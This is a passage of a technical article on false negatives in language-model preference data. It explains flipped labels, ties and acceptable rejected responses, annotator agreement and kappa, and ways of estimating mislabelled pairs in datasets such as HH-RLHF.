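# False negatives in preference data: when a narrowly rejected response is actually acceptable

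## What makes a rejected response a false negative

Preference data record which of two responses to the same prompt someone judged better. Developers collect them once a language model can already write fluently and follow instructions, and use them to move it towards the answers people prefer. Each preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Training on the pair makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one.

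In preference data, a false negative is a rejected response that is better than the chosen one, equally good, or worse but still acceptable. Most false negatives are probably near misses, rejected responses that scored only slightly below the chosen one. The three cases are easy to confuse because the pair looks the same in each.

### Making a preference pair

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the usual method. A developer draws two answers to a prompt from a model already trained to follow instructions, then asks a human labeller which is better. Variations are common. For Llama 3, Meta drew the two answers from two different models and asked annotators how strongly they preferred the winner, on four levels from "marginally better" to "significantly better". *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained only on pairs from the top two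 levels and discarded pairs with similar responses.

To build Nvidia's *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a public dataset of about 40,000 pairs, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked three to five people to rate each pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. They kept the three ratings that agreed best, discarded the pair if those were more than two points apart, and otherwise averaged and rounded them. Some pairs still came out at zero because annotators had leaned in opposite directions. Those pairs stayed in the published data, but Wang and colleagues did not train reward models on them. Annotators could also answer "Neither response is valid", and one such vote removed the pair. They had no equivalent option for saying that both responses were fine.

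Some preference pairs are produced by a fixed rule, with no human comparing the responses. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes such a rule for answers to legal questions. If the supplied documents contain the answer, the rule compares two responses on whether they attempt one, then on faithfulness to the documents, correctness and completeness, in that order. The first difference decides which response is preferred. If the documents do not contain the answer, the rule compares the responses only on whether they decline to answer. The rule produced 1,220 pairs from 3,600 comparisons. The other two thirds were ties, which the developers dropped.

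Close calls also become more frequent as models improve. Meta collected over a million comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 weekly batches, and *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the share rated "negligibly better or unsure" rose sharply across the batches. The later responses came from better models, so annotators increasingly had to choose between two good ones.

### From labels to scores

A reward model turns such comparisons into numbers. It is a model that developers train on preference pairs so that it gives any response a single quality score. The link between scores and labels is normally the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how often one response beats another:

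$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, and $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to that prompt. The left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a much higher score for $y_1$ gives a probability near 1. To fit the model, developers minimise the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the dataset, where $y_w$ is the chosen response (the winner) and $y_l$ is the rejected one (the loser). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this is ordinary logistic regression on score differences.

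The score margin is the difference $r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$. It can come from a reward model, an average of human ratings (as in HelpSteer3-Preference), or marks out of ten for each response.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt changes no probability. More generally, Rafailov and colleagues state that two reward functions imply the same preferences if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. A score of zero therefore has no fixed meaning, and a score of 0.6 may belong to an excellent answer on one prompt and a useless one on another. The fitted scores don't show the point below which a response stops being acceptable.

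Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad h_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of pairs. The model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives response $y$ the probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. The reference model, a frozen copy normally taken from the start of training, gives it the probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The difference between the logarithms of these probabilities, $h_\theta(y)$, measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of $y$ relative to the reference. The positive constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the method holds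 the model to the reference. With a larger $\beta$, the model has to move less to satisfy a given preference. The expression inside $\sigma$ is the implicit margin, the amount by which the model has raised the chosen response more than the rejected one.

The score margin describes the data and is fixed before training starts, whereas the implicit margin begins at zero and changes as the model trains. The DPO loss does not include the score margin, so at the first step every pair has the same loss, $\log 2$ or about 0.69, however far apart raters judged the two responses.

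### Flipped labels, ties, and losers that were good enough

A *flipped label* is the simplest kind of false negative, in which the rejected response is better than the chosen one. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, note that preference annotation typically has no "true label", because people may legitimately want different things. They treat each label as a random draw from a population in which some share $p$ prefers the first response. On that view, a label is flipped when most of the population would have picked the other response. This can happen because the annotator has a minority preference, or because the annotator was tired and guessed. Only guessing is an annotator error, but both produce the same label in the data.

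In a *tie*, the two responses are equally good, so which one is rejected is arbitrary and the label is neither right nor wrong. The Bradley–Terry model allows equal scores but has no tie outcome, so one response must always win. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses two older models that do include ties. In one of them, the Rao–Kupper model of 1967, a judge cannot detect differences below some threshold and calls them ties. Two texts almost never have exactly equal quality, so in practice a tie means a difference too small for the available raters or metrics to detect, and someone has to decide how small. For their translation data, Chen and colleagues sampled 32 translations of each sentence and treated the two with the closest automatic quality scores as the tied pair.

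The remaining kind is the loser that is *worse but acceptable*. The label is correct, because raters preferred the other response and would do so again, but the rejected one answers the question and would have satisfied a user. Recognising this case requires an absolute judgement of the response, which a comparison does not supply. *AIR* (2025) separates pairs scored 9 against 7 from pairs scored 3 against 1. The margin is two points in both, but the loser is a competent answer in the first and close to worthless in the second. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes data in which each response is graded good, normal or bad. When both responses in a pair are good, one is still marked as rejected. One of the paper's training variants gives such pairs the lowest of three weights, the same weight it gives pairs of two bad responses.

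Acceptability can be tested when all the correct answers are known in advance, though this is true of few real prompts. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, includes 102 prompts like "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers and many wrong ones. A reward model does well on these prompts if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

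### When a correct label becomes an error

A pairwise label records that one response beat another, so rejecting a worse but acceptable response is not in itself a labelling error. It becomes one when a training method treats the rejection as a sign that the model should not give that response.

KTO is a method that learns from single responses marked desirable or undesirable. Most public datasets held pairs, so Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, split them and labelled every winner desirable and every loser undesirable. They call this a "naive assumption" made for simplicity, and expect that a more careful conversion would work better. Under this conversion, a middling response that loses to an excellent one and beats a poor one enters the training data twice, once under each label.

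DPO is less blunt in theory. Its loss depends on the relative probability of the two responses, and if a pair had labels from many raters, the best implicit margin would be finite and would match the strength of their preference. Chen and colleagues show that for a true tie, the ideal DPO model keeps the same probability ratio between the two responses as the reference model. But a typical training pair has only one label. The loss on a single label has no minimum, because it keeps falling as the implicit margin grows. Training therefore pushes the margin wider without limit, whether the preference was slight or overwhelming and whether the rejected response was acceptable or bad.

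### Five responses to one prompt

Suppose a user asks how to get candle wax out of a tablecloth, and a model writes five answers. A reward model scores the best one at 1.0. The dataset uses that answer as the chosen response and pairs it with each of the other four as the rejected response. Those four score 0.95, 0.6, 0.2 and −0.5. The answer at 0.95 gives the same method as the chosen response in different words. The one at 0.6 is correct but long-winded. The one at 0.2 leaves out the step that removes the greasy mark, and the one at −0.5 recommends something that would ruin the cloth. A person checking the answers one at a time would pass those at 0.95 and 0.6 and fail the other two.

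If the scores are calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they imply match how often raters choose each side, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the following.

| Score of the rejected response | Score margin | Chosen response wins | A single label goes the other way | Would pass on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 51% | 49% | yes |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% | 40% | yes |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 69% | 31% | no |
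| −0.5 | 1.5 | 82% | 18% | no |

A single rater's label on the closest pair is almost a coin toss. If the dataset had taken its labels from one rater per pair instead of from the scores, on average about 1.4 of the four labels would have been flipped, with the best of the five responses rejected in favor of a lower-scoring one. Even the widest pair would be flipped 18% of the time. Inattention raises the rate further. In the model that Liu and colleagues use, an inattentive annotator picks at random, so inattention on one pair in five would raise the flip rate on the widest pair from 18% to about 24%.

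If the labels follow the table's direction, the response at 0.95 is effectively tied with the chosen response. Under the Davidson model, the other tie formula that Chen and colleagues adopt, and their setting in which evenly matched responses tie half the time, this closest pair would tie in 50% of comparisons, with the chosen response winning 26% and losing 24%. The response at 0.6 is worse but acceptable. Most raters would rightly rank it below the best answer, but a model that learned to avoid it would be avoiding a correct answer. Only the last two responses are true negatives.

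The verdicts in the last column came from someone reading the answers, not from the scores, because the margin could be 0.4 even if all five responses were dreadful.

The percentages depend on calibrated scores, and scores from real reward models are often poorly calibrated. Doubling every score in the example would not change the ranking, or a reward model's accuracy at picking winners, but the four win rates would become 52%, 69%, 83% and 95%. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes this kind of overconfidence as a common failure of Bradley–Terry reward models, with predicted probabilities drifting towards 1 whatever the real split of opinion. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a separate calibration step before using reward scores as measures of confidence.

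Choosing a reward model with a high benchmark score helps somewhat. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) compared the probability that reward models implied for the best of four responses on RewardBench 2 with how often that response was correct. Well-calibrated models tended to be accurate too, but the match was imperfect, and it was weakest for mathematics and for prompts with precise formatting constraints. Thies and colleagues suggest that confidence tracks correctness less well in these tasks because a small slip ruins the whole answer. They tested choices among four responses, whereas the table gives pairwise probabilities. Anyone who wants to read "51%" off a margin of 0.05 should first compare the reward model's predictions with repeated human labels on the same kind of pair.

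### The opposite meaning of the term

Some papers use "false negative" for nearly the reverse. In safety work the thing to detect is harm, so a false negative is a harmful response mistaken for a harmless one. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) use this sense in *HPS* when they say their method prioritises reducing false negatives. Because they cannot guarantee that lower-ranked responses are free of harmful content, they train a model to prefer the top-ranked response and reject all the others, with the heaviest penalty on those that score closest to the top. For the tablecloth question, this method would penalise the response at 0.95 most heavily. Reducing false negatives in the safety sense can therefore increase them in the preference-data sense. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that several responses may be valid and offer a version of the loss that counts more than one as preferred, but someone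 must first decide which ones.

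## Measuring how often people disagree about close pairs

Under the Bradley–Terry model, two raters who see a pair of nearly equal responses should often choose differently. Researchers test this by giving the same pairs to two people and counting how often they pick the same response. This agreement rate is 50% for two people who guess and 100% for two who never differ. Most published rates lie between 60% and 80%. The same rate can correspond to very different numbers of false negatives, depending on how much of the disagreement falls on close pairs and how the researchers counted ties.

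### The first agreement rates

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) hired people to choose the better of two short summaries of a Reddit post. On one subset of comparisons, these labellers picked the same summary as the OpenAI researchers 77% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, although they had written the instructions. The standard errors are 2 and 4 points, so the two figures may not differ. Pairs of labellers agreed on 72% of the training data. When measuring agreement, the researchers left out comparisons on which either person was indifferent.

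Two years later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reported similar rates for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. The contractors who labelled its training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired without the screening test the first had passed, agreed 77.3% of the time.

Anthropic's figure was lower. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which describes the dataset now known as HH-RLHF, Bai and colleagues (2022) compared their own choices with those of crowdworkers on about 320 pairs and found about 63% agreement. They had picked the workers for the quality of their writing, without checking their choices. They also suspected that the 320 pairs were a poor sample, because their reward model was several points less accurate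 on them than on the full test set. The dataset included a comparison only if the crowdworker had expressed more than the weakest available preference, so declared ties don't explain the low rate.

Agreement varies widely around these averages. Stiennon and colleagues reported agreement of about 65% for their least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons, and about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. The hardest comparisons were between two summaries sampled from the same trained model, and the easiest were between a model's summary and one written by a person. Preference pairs also usually consist of two responses from one model, so ordinary preference data are probably closer to the hard end.

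### From an agreement rate to an error rate

Suppose that one response in every pair is truly better and that each rater picks the wrong one with probability $e$, independently of the other rater. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate $a$ is

$$a = (1-e)^2 + e^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad e = \frac{1-\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

An agreement rate of 73% then implies that about 16% of labels are wrong, and 63% implies about 24%.

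The calculation assumes that all pairs are equally hard. If half the pairs in a dataset are instead easy, with 95% agreement, and annotators choose at random on the other half, with 50% agreement, the overall rate is 72.5%, practically the same as before. But fewer than 3% of the labels in the easy half are wrong, while the responses in the other half are tied and their labels are arbitrary. This dataset therefore has flipped labels on about 1% of its pairs and ties on 50%, compared with flipped labels on 16% and no ties when all pairs are equally hard.

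If an arbitrary label counts as wrong half the time, 26% of the labels in the second dataset are wrong, and 95% of those are in the close pairs. For a given agreement rate, the share of wrong labels is always higher when some pairs are harder than others. The 16% figure is therefore a minimum, provided that raters err independently.

Real data seem to lie between the two cases. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If all pairs were equally hard and the researchers erred as often as the labellers, agreement should have risen to about 78%, because a majority vote corrects many independent mistakes. If half the pairs were coin tosses, it should have reached only about 73%, because extra votes don't help on those pairs. A milder mixture, with 60% agreement on half the pairs and 84% on the rest, would give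 77%, with about three quarters of the wrong labels in the harder half. A five-point gain on part of one dataset is weak evidence, but it counts against treating every close pair as a coin toss.

Bai and colleagues measured more directly how doubt depends on the score margin by plotting how often their reward model picked the crowdworker's choice against the gap between its scores for the two responses. For a model trained only on helpfulness data, accuracy closely followed the logistic curve, rising from about 50% at the smallest gaps. Accuracy was lower for pairs in which both responses scored highly.

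The weakest assumption in the calculation is that raters judge independently, because they can share a bad habit and agree on the wrong answer. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of about 9,000 pairs and the first in 36.5%. They suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that annotators favoured whichever response they read last. Language models used as raters may share more habits than people do. On 300 pairs in *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time and language models over 90%. The models' higher agreement could reflect better judgement or a shared bias, and we can't tell which from the agreement rate alone.

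### Kappa

Two people who guess still agree half the time, and more often if one answer is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both people chose each option at their usual rates but without reading the responses. Kappa is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. When raters must pick one of two responses and each wins about half the time, $p_e$ is about 0.5 and kappa is about $2p_o-1$. Agreement of 73% then gives a kappa of 0.46, and 63% gives 0.26.

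Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all the answers are the same. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when an assistant should act on a user's remembered preferences, two people checked whether 200 pairs of test situations were well constructed. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but kappa was 0, because someone who accepted every pair without reading it would also agree with the second checker 99.5% of the time. On another question in the same study, the answers were more evenly split, and agreement of 99.25% gave a kappa of 0.985.

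For graded scales, researchers often use quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size. Answers four steps apart count sixteen times as much as answers one step apart. This suits a scale of quality but works poorly for close pairs. On a scale with no tie option, "A is slightly better" and "B is slightly better" are neighbouring answers, so two raters who give them incur the smallest penalty for any disagreement, even though they disagree about which response to reject. A dataset can therefore have a high weighted kappa even if the labels on its closest pairs are close to random.

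### What a tie option changes

Wang and colleagues gave the HelpSteer2-Preference annotators no way to call two good responses equal, because they wanted to discourage noncommittal answers and make people look harder for small differences. The results give this choice some support. The same annotators had scored each response for helpfulness on a five-point scale, and 45.5% of pairs with equal scores still showed a consistent preference. The responses in those pairs differed by less than one point on the scale, and a tie option might have hidden these differences.

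Forcing a choice doesn't remove ties, though. 22% of the pairs averaged zero, as did some in HelpSteer3-Preference. People choose a tie about as often when they have the option. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), where participants compared answers to their own past questions, 18% of the judgements kept were ties.

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) re-annotated 720 pairs from HH-RLHF, half from the helpful part of the dataset and half from the harmless part. Two of 33 computer science students labeled each pair. The instructions asked, in deliberately general terms, which response was better. Students could choose A, B or neither, and "neither" received 20%.

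The published results are enough to show how much the treatment of ties matters. The two students gave the same answer on 59% of pairs. On another 22%, one had a preference and the other had none. Since 20% of all labels were ties, both students must have declared a tie on about 9% of pairs. The same labels therefore produce four different agreement rates:

| How ties count | Agreement |
|---|---|
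| A tie is a third answer, and only identical answers agree | 59% |
| A tie against a preference earns half a point | 70% |
| Pairs with any tie vote are left out | about 72% |
| A tie is compatible with any answer | 81% |

Stiennon and colleagues used the third rule, and their 72% agreement between labellers is almost identical to the result here. This result is also well above the 63% that Anthropic's researchers reported for the same dataset, though the people and the pairs were different. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a comparison of openly available instruction-tuned models, uses the second rule, under the name "tie-discounted accuracy", and reports 72% for its annotators. A ten-point difference between two studies means little unless you know which counting rule each one used.

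The tie option makes it easy to separate the 19% of pairs on which the students picked opposite winners from the 22% on which only one of them had a preference. Forced choice would have mixed the two groups and made many of the labels arbitrary.

A tie option still doesn't show whether the losing response was acceptable. *How Far Can Camels Go?* asked annotators this directly. They agreed 84% of the time on whether a single output was acceptable, compared with 72% on which of two was better. Chance agreement differs between the two questions, so the real gap may be smaller. In *PairPref*, two people marked every acceptable reply in 400 situations and produced identical lists in 62% of them. This is a strict measure, because disagreeing about one reply makes the lists differ. They disagreed in only 26 situations about whether any reply was acceptable at all.

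### Why raters disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied why annotators disagreed in two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four annotators who could rate either response as slightly or significantly better, or rate the two as tied. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each judged by three to five annotators who scored each response separately from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference between these scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

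A pair counted as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one had a significant preference. By this rule, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Weighted kappa was 0.268 across all of MultiPref and 0.389 across all of HelpSteer2.

The rule leaves out pairs on which everyone had a slight preference or none, and many near misses are probably of that kind. It keeps pairs in which each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it, which make up 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Averaging gives both kinds of pair the same small score margin. Collecting several labels per pair makes it possible to tell them apart, as long as the dataset keeps the individual votes.

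Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. They built the list from 100 pairs per dataset, and three of the researchers tested it on 50 new pairs from each. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages in each column add up to about 160%.

| Cause | What divided the annotators | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | Which of two valid readings to answer | 20% | 22% |
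| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Style, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How expert the reader is | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether a safety concern justified declining | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether the model should have attempted the task | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | Answering against declining | 5% | 4% |
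| Refuse or refuse | Which of two refusals was better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements or broken output | 14% | 24% |

One prompt asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described itself as a robust and scalable server, and the other printed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are reasonable readings of the request. Another user asked whether gold or silver makes a better gift, and the two responses were 356 and 53 words long. In such cases, the rejected response is a false negative for the users who would have preferred it, and more careful annotators would not fix the label.

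Zhang and colleagues argue from the table that most disagreement reflects individual taste or unclear prompts, and that annotator error plays a small part. Factors such as verbosity, complexity and underspecification influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. Errors in the responses, which one annotator may notice and another miss, appeared in only 14% and 24%.

*Safe RLHF* (2023) reported that crowdworkers agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety when they judged the two separately, but 62% of the time when they had to give one overall preference. Some of the disagreement therefore came from how people weighed the two qualities against each other.

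The evidence that carelessness matters little is weaker. The taxonomy has no category for an annotator who skimmed the text or clicked at random, and the researchers inferred the causes from the responses without asking the annotators. Two answers from language models nearly always differ in length or layout, so a random disagreement would also look like a dispute about verbosity or format. Counting the same features in pairs where annotators agreed would help settle this. The researchers' coding was only moderately consistent, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. When the researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' study discussed their comparisons with each other, agreement rose to about 95%, which suggests that some of their differences were oversights. But that study used summaries, which have a clearer standard than open-ended chat, and discussion can also lead people to agree out of politeness.

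### How filtering raises agreement

Some published datasets have far higher kappas than these. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.890, which they attribute to stricter recruitment, quality control and the removal of outlying ratings. The earlier HelpSteer2-Preference shows how much the removal alone can do, because its developers published the figure at each stage:

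| Stage | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| All ratings | 0.489 |
| Keep the three most similar ratings, drop pairs where those are more than two points apart | 0.843 |
| Also drop pairs that average to zero | 0.878 |

The annotators were the same people throughout. Suppose five of them rate a pair −3, −2, 1, 2 and 2, where negative numbers favour the first response. The procedure keeps 1, 2 and 2 and records that the second response is better. The published ratings are nearly unanimous, but the original vote was three to two, and one of the outvoted annotators thought the first response much better.

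A kappa measured after such a filter shows how similar the remaining ratings are, not how likely a new rater is to agree with the label. Using it in the error formula would make the data look much cleaner than they are. Someone auditing a dataset needs the raw votes, or at least the kappa before filtering. Dsouza and Kovatchev saw a similar jump in kappa for the preferred response, from 0.40 to 0.64, when they removed the 13% of pairs with the largest disagreements.

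The strength of a recorded preference can depend on who collected it. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the general, science and code ratings cluster around "better" in both directions, whereas the multilingual ratings cluster around zero. Wang and colleagues note that the multilingual annotators came from a different vendor, and that the vendor for the other three groups may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgements. Easier multilingual prompts could also explain the difference. If training is the cause, a rule that drops every "slightly better" pair would remove more of one vendor's work than the other's, for reasons unrelated to the responses.

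### The same rater at two different times

Disagreement between two people suggests that they want different things only if each would give the same answer again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their first choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) for pairs they had first called "much better" and 58.6% (17 of 29) for "slightly better". With so few comparisons, chance could explain the gap between those two rates. A switch to "about the same" also counted as a change, so some of the changes were not reversals. Still, the developers distrusted the slight preferences enough to test their reward model only on the strong ones.

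These people were judging answers to their own questions, so nobody else's taste was involved. Two people with identical tastes who were each this inconsistent would also agree with each other only 68% of the time, so 68% agreement between strangers would not be evidence that their tastes differ. To estimate how much disagreement comes from taste, researchers need to know how often people agree with themselves and how often they agree with each other on the same pairs, but they rarely measure both.

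Dsouza and Kovatchev came close. Their students also scored each response separately from 1 to 5, at a different time, and the response with the higher score can be treated as the student's second vote on the pair. A student's two votes matched 60% of the time, and the votes of two different students making the direct comparison matched 59% of the time, so changing the question changed the labels almost as often as changing the person did. The gap was wider, at 88% against 81%, on a more lenient count that treats a tie as compatible with any vote.

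Also, most pairs that caused strong disagreement in one format did not do so in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that few pairs are ambiguous under every condition. But each pair had only two raters, who will often agree on an ambiguous pair by chance, so the overlap would have been low even if that conclusion were wrong.

A rater can waver for several reasons. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, separate genuine preferences from three other kinds of answer. A rater may have no opinion and answer only because the task requires it, may form an opinion on the spot from whatever stands out, or may misread the response or the task. They argue that developers should check for these before deciding how to combine raters' votes.

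Their evidence comes from scores between 0 and 100, not pairwise comparisons. In one dataset, the same person rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another, people rated how harmful various requests were, including three pairs that meant the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a person's ratings of the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points.

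Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistent raters change the final labels. They measured how much each person's harm ratings varied within a theme such as privacy, compared with random groups of that person's ratings. The more consistent half of raters scored requests as 13 points more harmful on average. The researchers then repeatedly drew panels of five raters and labeled a request harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Removing the less consistent raters flipped the majority label on 18.6% of requests.

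That figure is a poor guide to how many labels are wrong. Requests within a theme differ in how harmful they are, so a rater who notices the differences can look inconsistent. Small panels also change their verdict easily on borderline requests. In an appendix, 17 requests flipped when the panels came only from the consistent half of the raters, and 11 flipped when they came only from the inconsistent half. The paper doesn't compare these counts with panels drawn from a random half, which would show how many flips to expect by chance. It also doesn't show whether filtering raters this way makes a better reward model.

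Checking consistency need not cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They suggest 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to catch someone answering at random but leaves a standard error of about 10 percentage points on each rater's consistency rate. Pooling the repeats across raters would give a usable estimate for close pairs if the developer repeated enough of those pairs. Repeats would not identify a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", because that rater gives the same answer both times.

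## Estimating how many pairs in a finished dataset are mislabelled

Most published preference datasets give one label per pair and leave out the individual votes. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), an outsider typically has the prompts, two responses to each, and a label for which one won. Without a second vote on the same pair, an outsider can't calculate an agreement rate.

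One label per pair also can't separate mistakes from real differences of opinion. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use an equation for noisy feedback that, applied to a choice between responses A and B, reads

$$P(\text{label says A}) = (1-\mu-\nu)\,p + \nu$$

Here $p$ is the share of people who truly prefer A, $\mu$ is the chance that a true preference for A is recorded as B, and $\nu$ is the chance of the reverse. Suppose A wins 70% of the time on pairs of a certain kind. It could be that everyone prefers A and 30% of the labels are wrong ($p = 1$, $\mu = 0.3$), that 70% of people prefer A and no labels are wrong ($p = 0.7$, $\mu = \nu = 0$), or that 75% prefer A and the error rate is 10% in each direction ($p = 0.75$, $\mu = \nu = 0.1$). All three cases produce the same data. Pan and colleagues note that error rates generally can't be identified from noisy labels alone, and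 their own method needs a small set of clean labels.

An estimate therefore needs a check from outside the labels. Researchers have checked HH-RLHF with reward models, a general-purpose language model, a statistical test and new human raters. Each method counts something different as an error.

### Reward models that contradict the labels

A reward model learns from the whole dataset, so its scores can contradict a single label that goes against the general pattern. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, changing only the order of the training pairs. For each pair $i$ they averaged the ten score margins:

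$$\hat{\mu}_i = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10}\big[r_m(x_i,y_w)-r_m(x_i,y_l)\big]$$

A negative average means the models, on average, score the rejected response higher than the chosen one. About 25% of the training pairs had a negative average, and Wang and colleagues treat their labels as potentially incorrect. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of ways to clean preference data, also describes a negative gap as a sign of a possible mislabel.

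Some of the flagged labels are plainly wrong. One user asked how to study for a test efficiently. The chosen response was "That's a tough one", the rejected one was a paragraph of sensible advice, and the average margin was −5.86. Other pairs are effectively ties. When a user wanted help with an outdoor running routine, the chosen response asked what kind of running interested them and the rejected one asked what kind of program they wanted. The average margin was 0.0027, with a standard deviation of 0.22 across the ten models. A different ten models could easily have produced a negative margin, so whether such a pair counts as an error depends largely on chance.

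To check the margins, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label the validation set, then sorted the pairs by average margin into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of pairs in the highest group, 54.4% in the group nearest zero and 16.4% in the lowest. If its agreement rate on the training set's negative-margin pairs falls between those of the last two groups, GPT-4 would reverse between 46% and 84% of them, or roughly 11% to 21% of the whole dataset. It would also reverse many pairs with margins just above zero, which this estimate excludes. *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (2024), the published version of the study, treats GPT-4's labels as the true human preferences, though it acknowledges they are imperfect.

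Wang and colleagues also trained new reward models on separate tenths of the data, ordered by margin. Models trained on either of the two lowest tenths did worse than chance on the validation set, and those trained on either of the next two did about as well as chance. This is weaker evidence of mislabelling than it looks, because the researchers had selected the lowest pairs for having labels that contradict the pattern in the rest of the dataset. A model trained on those pairs would learn the opposite pattern even if the labels recorded a legitimate minority taste.

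The method can also miss errors, because the ten models are trained on the same labels they are used to check. A model that trains for long enough can fit a wrong label, which makes the margin positive. If annotators shared a habit, such as favouring longer answers, all ten models would learn it and score the affected pairs as the annotators did.

### Relabelling with a language model

A language model that never trained on the dataset avoids part of this problem. For *Elephant in the Room* (2024), Liu, Yi and colleagues had GPT-4 choose the better response in every HH-RLHF pair four times, ignoring the original label. They then sorted the pairs into six types:

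| Type | Rule | False negative? |
|---|---|---|
| Same | GPT-4 picks the chosen response at least three times | Only if the loser is acceptable |
| Opposite | GPT-4 picks the rejected response at least three times | Flipped label, if GPT-4 is right |
| Vague | Two votes each | Probably a tie |
| Toxic | The chosen response is toxic | No, the problem is with the chosen response |
| Repetitive | The two responses are identical | Exact tie |
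| Empty | One response is blank | Depends which one |

Liu and colleagues keep the "Same" and "Opposite" pairs as reliable and filter out the rest. They have no separate type for pairs whose rejected response was worse but acceptable. GPT-4 would rank that response below the chosen one, so the pair would go under "Same".

"Vague" also misses many ties. If two responses are so close that GPT-4 picks each half the time, the chance that its four votes split evenly is $6 \times 0.5^4$, or 37.5%. The other 62.5% of such pairs are divided equally between "Same" and "Opposite", so almost a third of true ties would look like flipped labels. Even if GPT-4 favours the chosen response 60% of the time, 18% of pairs would be classed as "Opposite".

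These figures assume that the four votes are independent, but four votes from one model share its biases, so they are closer to repeated votes from a single rater.

### Statistical detection

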